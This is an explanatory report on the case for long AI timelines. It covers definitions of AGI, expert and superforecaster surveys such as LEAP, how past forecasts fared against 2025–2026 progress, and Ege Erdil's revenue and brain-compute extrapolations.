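# Long AI timelines: a world in which AGI is 20 or more years away

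## What long timelines are and how AGI could come late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled professionals and at comparable cost. As of December 2026, no system meets that description. Researchers, investors and governments argue about when one will, and their estimates of the date are called timelines. "Long timelines" is the view that AGI will arrive in 2046 or later. Most heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, but some expert panels still give dates near 2050.

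### The vocabulary of forecasts

Forecasters usually sum up their view in a median date, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A median doesn't show how likely they think other dates are. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but he gives at least a 10% chance to dates after 2050. A person can therefore expect AGI to come early and still take seriously the possibility that it comes late.

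AI systems become more capable from one generation to the next mainly through growth in compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get a more capable system out of the same compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates that training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. Language models drafted the report and human researchers checked it. Increasing compute takes money and chips, while developing better methods takes researchers and experiments, which also use compute.

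A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human professionals on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. It then reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An employer could not rely on an agent with an eight-hour horizon to do every eight-hour job. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports METR's rule of thumb in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that agents always complete about a third of the tasks at their 50 per cent horizon, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. The professionals METR times are also new to the code. Someone who worked on it every day might need far less time, in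 some cases perhaps a tenth, and the AI's horizon would be much shorter if measured against that person.

### What counts as AGI

Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and adds that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition of AGI that suits their own plans.

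Some writers set the bar low enough that AGI is already here. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego made that case in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind, or superhuman abilities. They propose three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, the middle one is expert problem-solving in several fields, and the top one is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading models have reached the lower two, and that machines should not have to reach the third to count as generally intelligent, since most people never do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports a similar suggestion from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who compares the coding of the company's model Claude with that of the company's best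 engineers.

Other researchers measure how far current AI is from AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) took a well-educated adult as the standard, divided general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and adapted psychological tests to score AI on each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Newer models have since replaced both. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, leading language models are at the first level of Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, "Emerging AGI", and no public system has reached the "Competent" level, which matches what most people had meant by AGI.

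The researcher Ege Erdil sets a much higher bar still, the full automation of remote work. Erdil's median date for this is 2045, which Ord cites as a good example of long timelines. An AI could pass every exam a lawyer takes and still not meet this bar, because a lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, keep track of a case for a year and notice when something has gone wrong.

A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Ord defines it as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad.

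The choice of threshold can move a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median forecast for the full automation of labour. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

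The San Diego scholars object to economic measures of intelligence because they think speed and profitability may result from intelligence but are not part of it. They may well be right, but whether a firm can replace its accountants with AI depends on cost and reliability. So someone who accepts that today's models are generally intelligent can still expect that replacement to take until 2046.

### How "long" became short

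The meaning of "long timelines" has shifted, as Helen Toner (2025) described in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mostly avoids the term "AGI" because experts use it in such different ways. She writes instead of "human-level AI", a term whose vagueness at least prompts the reader to ask "human-level at what?"

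Toner recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it was bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of the century. One post from 2016 used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10 per cent by 2036. People with "short timelines" thought that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start on safety research and international agreements at once. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years, so they favoured ignoring the speculative dangers and working on the harm that simpler systems were already doing, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

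Both short and long timelines have since become shorter. Short timelines now mean a few years, and according to Ord's summary of the essay, many of the firmest believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A forecast of 2046 made in 2026 would only just have counted as "short" in the older sense. Wiblin calls even today's long timelines "ridiculously short", given how much a society would have to prepare.

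It is less clear how far the shift extends beyond the AI world. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the opening of Helen Toner's essay was posted, a reader objected that timelines had shortened among the people Toner knows. The reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon do their jobs, and suggested that the physicists might not have kept up with AI, or that technologists might underestimate physics.

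### What AI can do in December 2026

AI can be powerful even if AGI is 20 or more years away. By the middle of 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, the most METR's tests could measure. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Wiblin said in July that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once half expected had not come, but by December it had, and AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in the subject.

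The same models did much worse when the work was untidy. On GDPval, a set of well-specified professional tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of disordered files and competing demands, Fable did better than the other models but fully completed only about 3 per cent of tasks. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. These results date from July, and newer models have since been released. Still, given this contrast, a long-timeline world now means one in which AI is very capable but cannot yet replace most professionals.

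### Four routes to a late arrival

AI might lack some ability that professional work needs and that current training does not supply. Developers have made their fastest gains with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics but poorly for management, where the effects of a decision may take months to appear and even then nobody may know whether it was the right one. Wiblin argues that if skill at checkable problems carries over only weakly to other work, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at running a small business, and nobody outside the AI labs knows how strongly it carries over. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further and holds that language models cannot reach human level because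 they lack planning, contact with the senses and a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave. In the strongest version that Sarma and colleagues describe, such systems could not even design their own successors, so progress would have to wait for a human discovery.

Such arguments have a poor record. In 2025 sceptics said that AI agents would need world models and continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, before they could do significant jobs. At the end of that year agents became good enough to take on whole software projects with, as far as Wiblin could tell, no progress on either. More compute and more reinforcement learning had been enough. Even a real gap may close in less than two decades. LeCun himself spoke in 2024 of "several years if not a decade", though with a long tail of later dates.

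AGI could also arrive late if growth in compute, or in the money that pays for it, slows down. AI companies have expanded partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games machines. This can't continue indefinitely, since an industry using a quarter of the world's chips can grow only fourfold by taking the rest. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of chip and memory production by 2030, after which growth must come mostly from new capacity. The number of machines that print advanced chips is rising by only about 20 per cent a year. Investors might also lose patience sooner. AI has been through several "winters", years-long periods when research funding and interest fell sharply. Sarma and colleagues think another remains plausible, whether a technical plateau, a chip shortage, tight credit, public backlash or regulation sets it off.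 A slowdown around 2030 would postpone AGI to the 2040s only if a great deal remained to be done when it began.

Slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through firms and households, would delay transformative AI without necessarily delaying AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely in products and workplaces; and when its effects show up in productivity, employment or national power. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. But software spreads faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might even help firms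 to adopt it. Slow adoption could also delay AGI if it reduced revenue and left developers with less to spend on the next generation of models.

Governments could also deliberately delay AGI by law or treaty. The idea has gained support inside the industry. Wiblin, who declined to sign a well-known call for a pause in 2023, now thinks the benefits of slowing down will soon outweigh the drawbacks. He notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they want the capacity for a coordinated pause, and that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement seeking international tools to manage the speed of development. Most of this support is for creating an ability to pause, which does not yet exist, and the insiders Wiblin describes are asking for extra months or years. To delay AGI past 2046, restrictions would have to outlast several changes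 of government in every country able to build it. If the restrictions lapsed, developers might reach AGI quickly using the chips and knowledge built up in the meantime.

These routes to late AGI can reinforce one another. A missing ability would disappoint investors, and lower spending would leave less compute for the experiments that might produce that ability. The case for long timelines therefore depends on whether progress is likely to fall short of what laboratories and investors expect, and whether funders would then cut spending enough to turn a modest shortfall into a long delay. Long timelines also raise the question of what happens, over twenty years or more, to the people AI already harms. Earlier writers who believed in long timelines thought the answer was obvious, but the systems now in use are much more powerful than the ones they had in mind.

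## What surveys and forecasting panels expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AGI come from surveys of researchers, standing panels, small groups with their own forecasting models, and the heads of AI companies. Their dates range from "already here" to the next century. Over the past two years most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which affects how much to trust those who expect AGI late.

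### The LEAP panel

The most detailed recent forecast near 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The panel's experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also puts its questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

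The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, by 2025 standards. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This test is harder than matching skilled professionals, but more lenient on cost than requiring rough parity with human labour.

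The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If this happens, the experts' median forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the superforecasters' gives a 50% chance by 2047.

These figures imply roughly a 33% chance of AGI by the end of 2046, and so about a two-in-three chance that it comes later or never. Assuming AGI comes this century, the experts' probability of its arrival rises from 25% by 2039 to 50% by 2050. If it rises evenly, it reaches about 41% by the end of 2046. The experts give an 80% chance that AGI comes this century, and 0.8 × 41% is about 33%. Using the start of 2046 instead changes the result by about two points.

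The calculation is rough partly because the chance need not rise evenly between 2039 and 2050. A bigger problem is that the 80% and the 41% are medians from separate questions, and multiplying them may not give the median panelist's overall forecast. Suppose one panelist gives a 95% chance of AGI this century and a 20% chance that, if it comes this century, it comes by 2046. A second gives 80% and 70%, and a third gives 50% and 41%. The medians are 80% and 41%, which multiply to 33%. But the panelists' own overall chances of AGI by 2046 are 19%, 56% and about 20%, so the median is about 20%.

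Medians also hide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The question is also about a future vote. Some scholars already hold that AGI exists, so when a majority is reached would depend on both what AI can do and how strictly panelists read the definition.

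The panel expects AI to matter a great deal well before 2050. The institute asked about the "Technological Richter Scale", on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. They therefore gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above, an effect at least as large as agriculture's, but their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not exactly comparable, but many of the experts seem to think that AI could transform the world without passing the institute's test for AGI.

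### Other surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has run some of the largest surveys of AI researchers, writing to authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It received 2,778 replies in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that these researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The corresponding dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164.

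Researchers' forecasts have sometimes moved later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2019 put even odds on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is about the same as the one Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave more than a decade ago, although the definitions differ.

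Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus revised their estimates much faster. A graph in Ord's essay for Forethought shows that within five years, their average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI very soon. Its forecasters, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, update their dates for several milestones every few months. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

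In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AGI came forward by about a year and a half. One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Both had previously put the doubling time at five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now put it at four and Lifland at four and a half.

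*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple calculation in August based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and thought the gain was doubling every five months. He put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. The starting figure is the weak part of this calculation. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4.

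*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all its authors expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model's forecast was too slow in this case, but a model that was so wrong over three months could be wrong in either direction about the next ten years.

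Company leaders give the earliest dates, and they benefit if investors believe them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would almost certainly come by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but argues that it probably won't come true. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), two other leaders have said that AGI is already here, though neither defined it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared in September 2026 that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too.

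Toby Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He argues that because well-informed people disagree about the date, anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that their peers are almost certainly wrong, even though peers turn out to have the better view in about half of such disagreements. Many forecasters' own distributions are also wide. Kokotajlo's peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by then. Ord's forecast implies about a 40% chance of a date after 2046, based on interpolating between his median and the far end of his range on a logarithmic scale, which suits a long-tailed distribution.

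| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Even odds by | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AI researchers (Sandkühler and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers (Sandkühler and colleagues) | October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
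| Kokotajlo (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 90% by January 2050 |
| Lifland (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 90% by October 2070 |
| Ord (Forethought) | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 10% within 3 years, 90% within 100 |

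A forecaster with a short median can still see a chance of long timelines. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was less than four years away, but he gave a 10% chance that it would not exist by late 2070. An AGI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task would also be able to code, so his forecast implied at least a 10% chance that AGI would not exist by then either.

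### How wording and sampling change the answers

The two dates that AI researchers gave in 2023, 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation being automatable, cannot both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation is automatable. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of things like a client's trust or legal responsibility, which they do not consider tasks. Quoting only one of the dates can make the same researchers appear to expect either fairly short or very long timelines.

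AI Impacts also asks its timing questions in two forms. Some respondents give the probability of an event by certain years, and others give the years by which it reaches certain probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group kept both forms because earlier surveys showed that answers were sensitive to such differences. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points each person supplies and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. The further a date lies beyond the points people gave, the more it depends on the type of curve the analyst chose.

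LEAP's wording has also been disputed. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, settle most customer complaints, and make a song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's. Robots could unload the dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected that this was already close to AGI and that there was no option for anyone who expected less. One of the institute's researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The objection has since become weaker for software, because by mid-2026 the best models often finished tasks longer than eight hours.

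*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, identifies a more serious fault. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but it reported the average answers as probabilities, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The answers aren't probabilities, because a panelist who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" answers 30% whether they are certain of that result or think it only slightly more likely than not. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings. The AGI question in wave 8 doesn't have this fault, because the institute asked directly for the probability of a majority.

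Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave dates that spanned a much narrower range of years than AI researchers' dates had in 2023. Their question was more practical, since it covered 90% of tasks where AI Impacts had asked about all of them, but they were also a much more like-minded group. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers in 2023, paid those who took part and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not dominate the replies. About 15% responded. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

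### Forecasts since 2024 were mostly too slow

Ord's case for a wide spread treats well-informed forecasters as roughly equal, which is reasonable only if their records are roughly equal too. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been the furthest off, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated progress, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

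Forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. He was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median LEAP expert expected a score of 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd had predicted 23% by the end of that year, and he reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

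When wave 8 of LEAP opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It nearly reached that level before the survey closed. On 8 May, three days before the close, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which imagined an unusually fast route to AGI, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

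The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, released in September 2026, the median estimate of more than 1,000 respondents was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The LEAP experts were closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

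Forecasters did better on the economy, where most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at a steady rate, rising from 2% to 4% takes as long as rising from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one much sooner than it seems.

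His scoring is limited evidence because he was already known for arguing that AGI could come by 2030, and his forecasts cover a single 18-month period. The misses may also share a cause. If a faster trend after 2024 explains the errors in mathematics, programming and revenue, they count as a single surprise, and a slowdown could lead the same people to overestimate progress.

### Predictions that came too early

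For most of AI's history, the famous mistakes were on the optimistic side. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Similar predictions have continued to fail, with self-driving cars the best-known case outside the laboratory. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

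This result can be reconciled with Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because the two methods measure different things. The ledger records a prediction as a miss whether it is late by six months or by twenty years. Todd measured how late the predictions were and found that what the leaders expected in six months generally took between six and 18. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in a similar way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August they put it at 70–90%. Someone who had taken the optimists' timelines and made them 50% longer would have done better than most experts did. Simon's prediction shows that this rule does not hold in every period.

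### Whether benchmark errors should change the AGI forecasts

The LEAP experts underestimated AI in the short run, so their median date of 2050 for AGI may be too late as well. If events follow the course they expect but take half as long, counting from 2026, their median moves to 2038. The date by which they gave a 75% chance of AGI, conditional on its arriving this century, moves from 2065 to about 2045. Combined with their 80% chance of AGI this century, that gives about a 60% chance of AGI by the mid-2040s and about 40% for a later date or none. A bigger correction would reduce that 40%. Todd expected AI to take about five years to come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath, and it took a little over one. A correction that large, dividing the experts' 24 years by four, would put their median at 2032.

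It is hard to say how big the correction should be. The largest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the job that is hardest for AI. An AI that is decades ahead of schedule in mathematics may be on schedule, or behind it, in managing a hospital. But Todd gave the mathematics results such a low chance partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. That gap turned out to be small, and other gaps that forecasters rely on, such as the one between well-defined tasks and messy jobs, may be small too.

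The accurate forecasts of GDP and jobs are only weak evidence that AGI will arrive late. Little change over 18 months is a safe prediction for almost any technology, and people with short timelines predicted it too. The LEAP question is also about what AI can do and what it costs, so the benchmark errors are more relevant to it than to forecasts of growth or employment.

The panel has begun to correct its forecasts, but slowly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Wave 8 ended four months before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution and six months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, so the panel would probably give earlier dates if the institute asked again today. The benchmark record is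 a good reason to give late dates less weight than the panel does, but even if the experts were wrong by a factor of two, a late arrival would still be a substantial possibility.

Some of these forecasts also leave out events that could delay AGI. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continues without disruption, and the AI Futures forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty that stopped large training runs would violate both assumptions, so these forecasts are for a world that may have fewer obstacles than the real one. A median also doesn't show why forecasters expect a late date. Two experts might both say 2060, one because they think current methods lack something important and the other because they expect the money to run out. Thousands of answers are also not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. Most forecasters look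 at the same benchmarks and the same few trends in computing power and spending, so most of the forecasts will be wrong together if those trends break.

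## Arguments from revenue trends and from the number of steps required

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) gave even odds that remote work would be fully automated within about 20 years, and around a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. He objected that people with short timelines were extrapolating from a vague sense of how impressive AI had become. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over, so Erdil used revenue as his measure.

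### Erdil's revenue extrapolation

The method requires a revenue level that would correspond to full automation, and Erdil estimated it from current wages for work that can be done remotely. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives a world total of about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

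For the trend, Erdil used the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs. If its growth rate stayed constant, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought this linear projection too pessimistic and chose one in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about ten times more slowly after the dot-com bust.

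Nvidia's revenue has since grown to $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Four such quarters would total $463 billion. The $20 trillion threshold is 43 times as much, or 5.4 doublings away. If revenue doubles every year, it will reach the threshold in early 2032.

If growth slows by 30% per doubling, each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes one year, the sum is:

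1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + (0.43 × 5.95) ≈ 14 years

The last term covers the part of a sixth doubling still needed after the first five. Fourteen years from October 2026 is around the start of 2041. With today's revenue, the exact figure of 30% matters a lot, although Erdil wrote that it did not matter to his conclusion because any slowdown would mean a wait of several decades.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
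|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 2032 |
| 10% | 7 | 2033 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 2036 |
| 30% | 14 | 2041 |
| 37% | 20 | 2046 |

The sum is also sensitive to when the slowdown begins. If the next doubling already takes 1.43 years, every term is larger by the same factor, and a 30% slowdown also leads to 2046.

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Nvidia's annualised revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter, almost four times the steady increase Erdil had observed, so the linear growth he took as a warning has ended. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a 12% rise, which would double revenue in 18 months if sustained, but one quarter's forecast is weak evidence of a new trend.

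### Whether chip revenue measures automation

Companies buy chips to meet the demand they expect, and they use many of them for training and experiments, so Nvidia's sales could rise sharply without much automation. A more direct measure of automation was far less impressive. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Newer models have come out since.

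The threshold, on the other hand, may be much too high. Chips are only one cost of AI work, alongside electricity, buildings and the AI companies' own staff and profits. Employers would also have little reason to switch to an AI that cost as much as a person. About three-quarters of Nvidia's revenue is gross margin, so competitors could push its revenue down even as the number of chips in use rose. Remote work could therefore be fully automated with Nvidia's revenue far below $20 trillion. If the true threshold were $5 trillion, revenue would need to double 3.4 more times, and would reach it in 2032 even with the 30% slowdown.

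A smaller concern is that the reported revenue may be wrong. US securities regulators are looking into Nvidia's accounting, according to *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* in the Hürriyet Daily News. The inquiry is at an early stage, its focus is unclear, and it may end without charges. If revenue were overstated by 10%, the constant-growth date would move by only about two months.

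People with short timelines also use revenue. In August, Lifland and colleagues added it as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and were surprised that all three gave similar dates. Revenue trends do not by themselves support a late arrival. Erdil's date is later because he set a high threshold and assumed a slowdown.

### Erdil's estimate from the human brain

Erdil also argued that AI able to do all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Their advantage shrinks as the work gets closer to what brains evolved to do. He calculated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each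 top-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out.

He assumed that one brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so all living people's brains together perform about 10²⁵. If chip prices keep falling on trend for 20 years, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ calculations. $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ calculations, or about 10²⁶ a second, ten times as many as all human brains perform. At the end of 2024, all Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹ calculations a second, as many as four million brains.

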